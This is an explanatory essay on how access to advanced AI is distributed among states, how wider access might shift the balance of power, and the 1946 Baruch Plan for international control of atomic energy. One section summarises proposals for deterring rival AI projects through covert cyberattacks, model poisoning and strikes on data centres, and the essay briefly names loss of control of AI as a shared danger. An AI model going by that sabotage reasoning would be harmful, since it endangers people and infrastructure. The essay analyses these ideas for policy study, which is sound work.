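# Access to advanced AI, the balance of power among states, and the role of the United Nations

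## Access to AI and who has it now

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and most other states depend on those companies for AI. Access to advanced AI means what a state can do with the technology, from using a foreign company's chatbot to building a leading system at home. Governments disagree about how much access each state should have, because AI already matters to armies and economies and because suppliers can cut off access. They also disagree about whether an international body, above all the United Nations, should have a say. Governments had similar arguments about atomic energy after 1945 and later about mining the deep seabed.

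An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust during training until the model predicts text, images or other data well. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. Running the finished model also takes a little compute for each request. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. Many developers keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Export controls are laws or orders that forbid the transfer of a technology to foreign states or persons, or require a licence for it. Since 2022, the United States has applied them to sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries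 (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*).

### Four levels of access

A health ministry in a country with good hospitals but no AI industry might want a model that summarises patient records and drafts referral letters.

At the first level, the ministry uses a model through a company's service. Its staff send each record to a data centre, often abroad, where the company's model processes it and returns a summary. The ministry needs little money to start and can use a frontier model from the first day. But the company can close the account, and the government whose laws bind the company can order it to. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that technology firms could also cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

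The second level is running a copy. The ministry downloads an open-weight model and installs it on servers rented from a cloud company. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the work of 40 scientists from all regions, lists two advantages for a state: the producer cannot revoke access, and sensitive data can stay in the country. But the cloud company can still end the lease, or its home government can force it to, and the ministry would then have to find other hardware to run the model. The ministry also has no claim on the developer's next model, which may not be open-weight.

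Buying the chips takes the ministry to the third level. It can then run the model in its own building and retrain it on local records and languages, and nobody abroad can stop this by closing an account or ending a lease. A foreign supplier, or the supplier's government, can still refuse the next order. That threat grows with time because chips quickly become outdated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *AI chips* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that pace held, a ministry that lost its supplier after one purchase would still have the same machines three years later, while the market would be selling about fifteen times as much computing power each quarter.

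At the fourth level, a state builds frontier models itself. A ministry could not do this alone, so here it stands for its whole government. With a few racks of chips, the ministry could train a small medical model, but that is still the third level. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cost and power needs of the leading machines had roughly doubled every year. The largest known AI cluster in March 2025, US company xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion, and drew as much power as 250,000 households, according to the same paper.

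A state that got this far would not need anyone else's model, but it would still need chips. The United Nations panel reports that single firms hold 80 percent or more of the world market at several steps of chip supply. ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon; TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the leading chips; Nvidia of the United States designs them. Pilz and colleagues point out that the United States could block chip sales to a foreign project that threatened its lead. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, concludes that no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure every layer of the technology for itself, and that the rest choose among forms of "managed dependency". The exception for those two countries seems too generous, since American companies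 rely on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

Moving to a higher level of access brings more control but may mean using a weaker model. A ministry that rents a closed frontier model will often have a better one than a ministry that hosts an open copy. How much better depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Späth puts the lag at a matter of months but warns that it may grow.

None of the levels guarantees that patients benefit. Benefiting them requires absorption, the ability to put a technology to wide use, which depends on skills, institutions, electricity and money. The United Nations panel gives the example of India, where AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat the people found to have the disease.

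### The present distribution

Officials and journalists most often quote figures that put about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power in the United States and about 15 percent in China. The figures come from Pilz and colleagues, who searched company announcements, news reports and existing lists for large AI clusters, meaning groups of linked chips on one site. They kept the clusters with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine at the time, about 500 in all, and added up performance by country as of March 2025. The United Nations panel published the same shares in July 2026, when the count was more than a year old, with 10 percent for the rest of the world.

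Such a count can include only publicly known systems. Pilz and colleagues estimate that theirs captures 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, and coverage varies widely by company. They found about 43 percent of the chips that public estimates attribute to Meta, under 5 percent of Google's and none of Apple's. Among Chinese companies, they found 3 percent of ByteDance's and none of Tencent's. They still trust the national shares because a comparison with an outside estimate of China's total suggested that they had missed about as much there as in the United States. This supports the rough proportions but only weakly supports the exact numbers, since by their own account one added system can shift the distribution noticeably. A US Federal Reserve (2026) note that uses Epoch AI's cluster data treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Epoch AI has since retired the dataset, according to its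 *GPU Clusters* page.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a count of AI compute based on customs records, which is a better guide to the situation in late 2026 than counts that depend on what owners announce. The records give a good idea of where advanced AI chips go because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that encloses and connects them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that the American share of new compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. It also says that China held about 18 percent of the chips by number but only 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips.

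The distribution of chips also looks different when they are counted by owner instead of location. A data centre that Microsoft owns in Europe, for example, counts as American by owner and European by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and just over 5 percent to all Chinese companies together. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total.

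The ownership count leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries and chips that smugglers bring into China in violation of US law. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's totals, the median would raise the Chinese share from 5 percent to about 8 percent. That is a substantial increase for China, but it closes little of the gap.

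These differences explain why published totals for the two countries' share of AI compute vary. The often-quoted 90 percent is the sum of 75 and 15, and it measures the performance of known clusters by location. The total from the customs records is 82 percent. In July 2026 the technology news site The Next Web, in its article on the UN panel's report, described the 90 percent as a share of the compute that trains the most capable systems. That is a different quantity, because data centres spend much of their time running models and doing other work, and Epoch AI notes that a good part of the world's AI compute serves companies other than the top laboratories. The two countries do account for nearly all the compute that went into training notable models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's data.

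No version of the total measures what a government can control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the positions in the AI supply chain that a country's companies hold from those on its territory. Swiss-based companies hold nine positions, and Swiss territory has one. Vietnam-based companies hold one, and Vietnamese territory has four, including plants that assemble and test chips. A government can tax and regulate a foreign-owned plant on its territory, and it can give orders to a company headquartered in the country, but Liu and Turobov think neither connection is enough to establish control.

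Investment is more lopsided than compute. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The figure for China was $12.4 billion, one twenty-third as much, The Next Web (2026) reported from the same survey. This comparison overstates the American lead, because much Chinese investment comes through government guidance funds, which counts of private investment omit. Quartz reports a caution in the survey that the figure significantly understates Chinese spending. The US government is a small investor by comparison, with AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024 totaling about $20.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI, less than a tenth of US private investment in 2025 alone.

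The American lead is much smaller in models than in chips. The United Nations panel counts 59 notable models from US institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. The Next Web reports 50 American and 30 Chinese models, which is nearly the same ratio. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), and the lead had changed hands more than once in the preceding year. The large American advantage in chips lets companies train more models and serve more customers at once, but it has not produced an equally large advantage in the best single model.

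Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 31.3 percent of working-age people in the United States used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in the first quarter of 2026. The country ranked 21st in the world, behind South Korea at 37.1 percent. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1 percent, according to Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026). The average was 27.5 percent in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 15.4 percent in the Global South, and the gap was widening.

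According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the company derives these numbers from activity on its own products and adjusts them for each country's devices, internet access and population. The numbers are least reliable for the countries where access is most in question. Many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa are assigned their region's average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), and coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is thin. The ranking still shows that a country can use AI heavily without building it. Nearly all of that use is access at the first level, which is the easiest to withdraw.

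### Powers and their demands

In international relations, a great power is a state so strong that others must take it into account everywhere. In AI, the great powers are the United States and China. A middle power has real economic or technical weight but does not build the leading models. Segal counts India, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and the European Union among those that hope for an advantage in some part of the technology. The balance of power is the distribution of military, economic and political strength among states. AI is an unusual source of such strength because private companies own most of the compute and make the models, so a government's strength in AI depends partly on its relations with them.

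Governments want four things from access to AI, and these aims conflict. The United States wants to keep a lead, partly through export controls. Many developing countries want wide sharing, which diplomats call benefit sharing. It would give states that do not build advanced AI a part in it through access to models, resources such as compute, or money. Middle powers want independence, so that no foreign company or government can switch off the software their hospitals use. The fourth aim is a bargain in which a state receives access and in return accepts limits on what it does with AI, as well as safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that it keeps to those limits. Wide sharing shortens the lead that the United States wants to protect. Independence undermines the bargain because a supplier can hardly enforce limits on a state that no longer needs it.

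## How wider access can change the balance of power

Sharing AI can end the leading state's lead, tie other states more closely to the leading state, or barely change the balance of power. Scholars disagree about which to expect because they have different views of how a state turns access into strength.

### Leadership

Suppose a year before anyone else, one state builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most valuable intellectual work at least as well as people do. The state could run thousands of copies of the system as AI researchers. They would build a better system, which would do the next round of research faster. Segal writes that if models can improve themselves in this way, the gap between the AI powers and their followers could keep widening, and middle powers would never catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational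 Awareness* (2024) that even a short lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could be decisive in war.

On this view, every kind of access shortens the leader's head start by some months. A rival with a copy of the model could run the same AI researchers on its own machines. A rival with only an account could still use the model for its own research, or try distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs to copy part of its ability. If the argument is right, the lost months matter more than anything the leader could earn by selling access.

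James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, rejects the military conclusion. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the US research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he cites North Korea. It has 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it because it could destroy cities in return. To invade safely, an attacker with AGI would have to disable every warhead on the first attempt, without being able to rehearse against the real target. The defender could cut its command systems off from outside networks, choose its moves at random, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon also doubts that a brilliant weapon design would quickly become a working force, since factories and armies depend on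 thousands of small decisions by people with different goals.

This argument is persuasive for nuclear-armed states, but there are only nine of them. Brazil and Indonesia have no nuclear weapons, and a foreign lead in AI could expose them to pressure that North Korea can ignore. Fearon also accepts that AGI could bring massive economic growth, so a lead might be very valuable even if it didn't make conquest possible.

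Recent experience has so far given little support to the leadership argument, which holds that an advantage in AI reinforces itself. In the year to March 2026, the lead in models passed back and forth between American and Chinese companies. But the argument's supporters expect this feedback to become strong only when models do most of the research, so a close race before then does not refute them.

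Governments may act on the belief that reaching AGI first brings an advantage, whether or not it is true. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants debated how the United States should respond if China might reach AGI first. Their views on the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered options that would help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

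### Absorption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks leaders should focus on how widely a technology is used rather than on who invents it first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which he discussed with The Wire China, is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, that keep improving and are used in almost every industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the day, but the United States became the leading economy. According to Ding, this was because the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and trained a large number of ordinary engineers to use them. A century later, Japan excelled at making chips and consumer electronics, but American firms used computers more widely.

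A country with weaker AI can come out ahead of a country with stronger AI if it uses the technology more widely. A crude index illustrates this by multiplying the capability of a country's best AI by the share of its economy that uses AI. A country with a capability of 100 and use in 20 percent of its economy scores 20, while a country with a capability of 80 and use in 50 percent scores 40. The second country would stay ahead as long as more than a quarter of its economy used AI.

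The multiplication assumes that AI adds strength evenly wherever people use it. That is reasonable for bookkeeping or crop forecasts but not for some military work. One team with the best model might find a software flaw that gives its side a way through an enemy's air defences, and no number of offices using the second-best model would make up for that.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania applied similar reasoning to armed forces. He compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, rather than to a particular weapon, because these technologies are useful to almost every part of an army. His earlier book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that who gains from a military innovation once others can copy it depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must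 change to use it. The British navy built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies got far more out of them in the Second World War because they rebuilt their fleets and their officers' careers around aircraft.

If Ding and Horowitz are right, wider access mostly helps states that are already prepared. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calls deploying AI "fairly independent" of developing it. It cites the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which use AI heavily and invested early in fast internet and digital training. A poor country with the same legal right to the same model would gain much less, at least at first.

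A European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025 suggests that firms can have access to AI and still use it little. Only 7 percent of the firms used AI significantly, and 27 percent did not use it at all, though they could buy most of the same models as their American competitors. They most often named a lack of AI skills as the barrier to wider use. The survey relied on the firms' own reports, and how much a firm uses AI is a poor guide to what it gains, but a lack of access does not easily explain these answers.

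Wide use also causes losses, which the index leaves out. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) measures advantage as the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. If a country rushed from 20 to 50 percent use, its losses could grow as fast as its gains.

The argument that a country's power depends on how well it absorbs AI is weakest where AI might do that work itself. Earlier technologies took decades to spread because people had to retrain and firms had to reorganise. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* predicts that AI competition will also be a marathon. But a system that could do a whole job, including adapting itself to the workplace, would need fewer trained staff. Countries would then gain power sooner after getting access to AI, and being first would matter more.

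### Preventive war

States have time to adjust when power shifts slowly, but if it shifts quickly, the state losing ground may attack while it still has the advantage.

War destroys things that both sides value, so some division of what they are fighting over would almost always leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides today fails because one side will have reason to break it later and no authority above states can enforce it. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell showed that preventive wars, first strikes and wars over strategic territory can all result from a large and rapid shift in power.

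In this example, two states divide a prize worth 1 each year, such as influence over a region. The leader would win a war today with probability p1 = 0.75. Its rival is about to gain access to advanced AI, after which the leader's probability of winning will be p2. War causes losses of cA to the leader and cB to the rival, both equal to 0.05 a year. Both states give each year d = 0.9 times the weight of the year before, so this year counts for a tenth of the total and all later years together for nine tenths.

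If the leader fights now, it can expect p1 − cA, or 0.70 a year on average. If it waits, the best it can do this year is to keep the whole prize, worth 1. From next year it must offer its stronger rival at least what the rival could get by fighting, 1 − p2 − cB, and it keeps the rest, p2 + cB. So the leader fights now if

p1 − cA > (1 − d) + d(p2 + cB)

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.145 + 0.9 × p2, so the leader fights if p2 will be below about 0.62. A fall from 75 to 65 percent would therefore not lead to war, but a sudden fall to 50 percent would.

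An enforceable promise could prevent this war. Suppose the rival promised to leave the leader 0.75 a year forever. The leader would get more than the 0.70 it expects from fighting, and the rival would get 0.25 instead of 0.20. But once the odds were even, the rival could get 0.45 by fighting, so it would demand more than 0.25, and the leader can foresee this. Fearon stresses that a state in this position attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

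The calculation is heavily simplified. It assumes that both states know the odds and care only about their average share, that they can divide the prize in any proportion, and that a war is final and the winner takes everything. It also assumes that access alone changes the odds, in one step, and that the leader sets the terms after the shift, as the declining state does in Powell's version. In Fearon's version the rising state sets them, which gives the leader more to fear. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example at a time.

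| Change to the example | The leader fights if its later chance of winning will be below |
|---|---|
| None | 62 percent |
| The rising state sets the later terms | 72 percent |
| War costs each side 0.10 instead of 0.05 | 51 percent |
| The states put a weight of only 0.5 on the future | 35 percent |
| War costs each side 0.35 | It never fights |

Patience makes this war more likely because a patient leader worries about every later year of weakness, while one that cares little about the future is content to enjoy the whole prize this year.

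If the leader's chance of winning a war falls to 50 percent over five years, by five points a year, the rival does better to wait until it is stronger than to fight early. The leader can therefore keep the whole prize for five years and 0.55 a year afterwards. That is worth about 0.73 to the leader, slightly more than the 0.70 it expects from war, so it does not attack. Powell's general rule is that war breaks out when power is about to shift in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has taken what it could secure by force.

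Two states could therefore agree on how quickly to widen access. They might start with access to a service, move on to chips years later, and hold back anything that would push the leader's chance below 62 percent. The rising state has reason to accept such limits because they protect it from attack. Fearon sees the same logic in the old European practice of "compensation", by which a power that gained territory allowed its rivals to gain some too. The stages would have to be small. Powell calculates, for bargaining over strategic territory, that if war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, a concession makes fighting certain only if it shifts the odds by at least 11 percentage points at once.

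Somebody would also have to check that both sides kept to the stages, because a state could agree to a slow pace and secretly go faster. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that this is harder to check for AI than for nuclear technology. Civilian and military AI often work identically, so inspectors would need to look deep into a state's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and set standards that make military systems recognisable.

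History supports a modest version of the theory. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power and accepted a serious risk of war partly for that reason. Yet they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon concludes that preventive thinking made war more likely but did not cause it alone. Chatbots in hospitals would probably not have a stronger effect than the Russian army did. A supplier of AI can also cut off access, an option that would harm it less than war and that the formula omits. The United States did this in June 2026, when it withdrew two AI models from foreign users.

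Withholding access can create the same danger, because the state without AI is then the one losing ground. Suppose a follower has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today and will have 10 percent after its rival builds superintelligence. With the same costs and weight on the future as before, fighting now is worth 0.35 to it and waiting about 0.24, so it would fight even though it would probably lose. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to this case, finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state has superintelligence.

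### Deterrence and sabotage

The table's last row, where the leader never fights, is close to what the political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected of nuclear weapons. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) argues that a state needs only a few bombs that would survive a first strike to threaten an attacker with more damage than it could possibly gain, a danger obvious even to reckless rulers. Waltz therefore expected more nuclear states to mean fewer wars, provided that the weapons spread gradually and each new owner had time to build a secure force.

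Scott Sagan argued the opposite case in a 1995 book with Waltz, focusing on the organisations that hold the weapons. He argued that officers may favour preventive war, that services may leave bombs exposed through routine or rivalry, and that complicated systems have accidents. His *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documented false alarms and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis. The conflict between India and Pakistan near Kargil in 1999 gives some support to each side. It took place a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, but the fighting stayed limited.

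Waltz's argument applies poorly to AI. The peace he describes depends on a threat that everyone can see and nobody can remove, and an account with a foreign AI company provides no such threat. Sagan's concerns apply more readily, because each new user is another organisation that can make mistakes. Many of the new users would not be states. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon expects the worst security effects of AGI to come from individuals and small groups that use it to make biological or chemical weapons. Threats of retaliation work poorly against such people because they have no territory to lose.

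*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposed another kind of deterrence, in which states threaten each other's AI projects. They argued that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. A state that feared this could spoil a rival's training run with a covert cyberattack and, if that failed, damage the data centre. Neither side would bid for dominance, because each would know that doing so would provoke such an attack.

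The three authors called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that such a standoff may arise by default. It describes escalation from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. In the best case, no state attacks because the threat alone makes states hold back.

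The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on timing. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), describes the proposed sabotage as preventive. A nuclear power can retaliate after missiles have landed, but a saboteur has to act before the dangerous system exists, based on a guess about what a rival is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but a better training method may exist only in one laboratory's files. A state that cannot see such advances might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

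Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that the victim of a cyberattack or an assassination may not know whom to punish, which weakens any threat of retaliation. He lists other ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. States can harden or hide their facilities, or they can reward restraint, for example by sharing technology, so that a rival prefers the present situation to an attack. Wider access then helps keep the peace, because a follower that expects a share of the benefits has less reason to bomb the data centre that produces them. But the follower has to believe it will get that share, and a leader that could cut it off after pulling ahead faces the commitment problem again.

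Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons also weakens the case for sabotage. If a follower can still deter an invasion with its own nuclear weapons, a rival's superintelligence does not threaten its survival as MAIM supposes. Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe, so even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could start a war. This is a good reason to calm such fears, but not to build a policy around threats of sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, however fast the AI race moves.

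Contributors to the RAND collection also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks that a faster and more open race could be safer, since it would shorten the period in which nobody knows what anyone else has. Miles Brundage thinks that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. In the bargaining example, a slower shift kept the peace, but that example assumes that both sides know the odds, while Kreps is concerned with uncertainty about a rival's strength.

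Formal models of the race tend to produce sabotage too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single-round game between the United States and China. Cooperation by both would bring the most economic growth, but each has reason to sabotage the other no matter what the other does, so both do. Repeating the game, which often helps players cooperate, makes the competition worse in this model, as does the prospect of sudden "wonder weapons" or a first strike. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers shared by both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, and it takes the form of nonproliferation, which would narrow access for everyone else.

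Results like these depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses. Another RAND model leaves the payoffs open to dispute and lets users compare strategies under different views of the first-mover advantage and the risks of AGI. Games with human players have a different weakness, which is that no lives are at stake, but they do show what people find tempting. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that in a board game about the future of AI, governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI".

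### Dependence

A state that shares AI can gain power over the states that come to depend on it. The economist Albert Hirschman described how trade can have this effect in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which drew on Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours before the Second World War. Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two percent of Germany's. Ending that trade would have badly hurt only Bulgaria, so Germany could ask for political favours in return for continuing it.

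A country whose hospitals, banks and tax office all run on one foreign AI service is in Bulgaria's position. Losing that customer would barely affect the company, while the country might take years to replace the service. The country's position also worsens as it uses the service, because fees from foreign customers help to pay for the next model, local engineers learn the supplier's tools, and local firms build their own software on top of them. CFR describes a similar feedback loop that favours the United States, since developers around the world begin with American platforms.

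The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a think tank in Washington, bases a strategy on this effect. It recommends that the United States promote its AI infrastructure and applications abroad while preserving its lead at the frontier. Of the four levels of access, other states would get plenty of the first and perhaps the third, while the United States would try to keep the fourth for itself. CNAS sees these exports as a way to expand American influence, whereas someone who believes only in the leadership argument would see each one as giving away part of the American lead.

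This strategy can drive customers away. A supplier that uses its leverage even once warns every other customer, and those that can will look elsewhere. Chatham House, a London research institute, reports that governments already want more independent AI, even where it costs more or works less well. It expects this could lead to a market with several centres, especially if competition shifts from building the best model to spreading and applying good ones. The institute admits that this forecast is speculative, and Segal doubts that AI sovereignty, meaning a nation's control of its own AI supply, is realistic for most countries. If he is right, customers will stay with their suppliers even when they are unhappy with them.

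Suppliers also depend on others. CFR notes that Nvidia relies heavily on China for critical minerals, so China's control of materials gives it leverage against American control of chips. Hirschman's point applies to suppliers too, since the side that can better do without the other has the advantage. A middle power that makes something no one else does, as the Netherlands does with its lithography machines, can bargain on better terms than its total computing power would suggest.

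### Where the predictions differ

The leading state could open a frontier model to all countries either by offering a service that it can withdraw or by allowing the developer to publish the weights, which nobody can recall. The five arguments lead to different forecasts.

| Argument | A service the supplier can withdraw | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Rivals gain some ground through research use and distillation | Rivals with enough chips match that model at once |
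| Absorption | Well-prepared states gain most, over years | Much the same, but users also need their own hardware |
| Preventive war | Little danger while the leader can reverse the shift | More danger if military odds change in one jump |
| Sabotage | Followers have less reason to attack, unless they expect a cut-off | Followers have less reason to attack until the next model |
| Dependence | The supplier gains leverage | The supplier loses most of its leverage over that model |

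The leadership and dependence arguments disagree most about the service. One way to compare them is to observe what happens after a supplier cuts customers off. If the customers have a good substitute within months, the supplier had little leverage, and its threats will be less effective next time. If they make concessions to get the service back, they depended on it. The effect on the lead is measured separately, by whether rival laboratories fall further behind once they can no longer use or copy the model.

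If absorption matters, then among countries with the same access to AI, those with more skills and better infrastructure should pull ahead in output, and the gap should last even when another country develops the best model. Economists can test this without waiting for a crisis. So far, there is much better evidence on AI use than on output. CFR reports that productivity gains from AI remain uncertain, even where many firms have adopted it.

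The theory of preventive war is much harder to test. It predicts peace when access spreads slowly, and war only when a state expects the military odds to turn sharply and quickly against it. Ten peaceful years of slow diffusion would therefore be consistent with both the theory and its critics' view.

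## The Baruch Plan of 1946: international ownership of atomic energy

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a greater lead than any state has in AI today. In 1946 it nevertheless offered to put atomic energy under a new United Nations authority, which would have run the dangerous plants everywhere, and to give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union refused the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949.

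Officials in Washington disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, wrote in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, usually said twenty years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies these events for lessons about AI, explains that Groves was counting on a secret American effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. Few people could challenge his estimate because few knew its basis. A government that expects to lose its lead in four years has much more reason to trade it away than one that expects to keep it for twenty.

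In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against the bomb and that no nation could monopolise it. Two months later the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states to propose controls.

### Why the planners gave up on inspection alone

The American proposal began with five consultants to the State Department. David Lilienthal, head of a large public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of its technical ideas. Their report to a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

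Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first considered a scheme in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. They thought it would fail because peaceful and military atomic work are the same for most of the process. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can go on to enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what the owner intended. The report cites an estimate that a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Good engineers would not want the job, and inspectors who did no research could not look for a factory built on a principle they had never heard of. Each government would also know how much its rivals could hide, which would tempt it to start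 a secret programme of its own.

The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and operate everything dangerous, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Countries and companies would keep the safer activities, such as small research reactors. This would make inspection much easier, because any government found running an enrichment plant would be in violation, whatever the plant was for.

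This scheme relied on two technical claims. The first was that producing atomic energy on a large scale required uranium, so control could begin at the mines. The second was that the authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, which would make it unusable for bombs but still good for power. The authority could then lease fuel to any country without much risk. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the process, and other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that denaturing never proved workable. Without denaturing, the authority would have had to keep far more of the civilian industry under its own control or accept more risk.

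The consultants also planned for the authority's collapse. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that if governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would end up with all of them. This would have deliberately ended the American lead. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the planners accepted that their scheme would speed up the loss of the monopoly, which they thought was coming anyway. Acheson's committee estimated that the information other states needed just to discuss the plan could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by a year.

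### What Baruch proposed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed the plan before he spoke to the commission on 14 June 1946. The text is in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

Baruch's proposed authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could research atomic explosives, because it would need to know more than any violator to recognise violations. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch moved mining and refining from the authority to private industry, but his speech was vaguer, putting uranium and thorium under the authority's "dominion" and leaving the exact arrangements to depend on the deposit.

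The authority's inspectors would have the right to enter any place, and would do much of their checking in the course of ordinary work. Geologists surveying a region for uranium, for example, would notice a secret mine. The system would take effect in stages set by the treaty. One of the earliest tasks would be a complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium, and the United States would release more of its knowledge as later stages began.

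Baruch went well beyond the consultants on punishment. He wanted penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. He warned that a country might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be no time for long debate. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers on the Security Council could veto action against any state, including itself. Baruch demanded that they give up that right in atomic matters.

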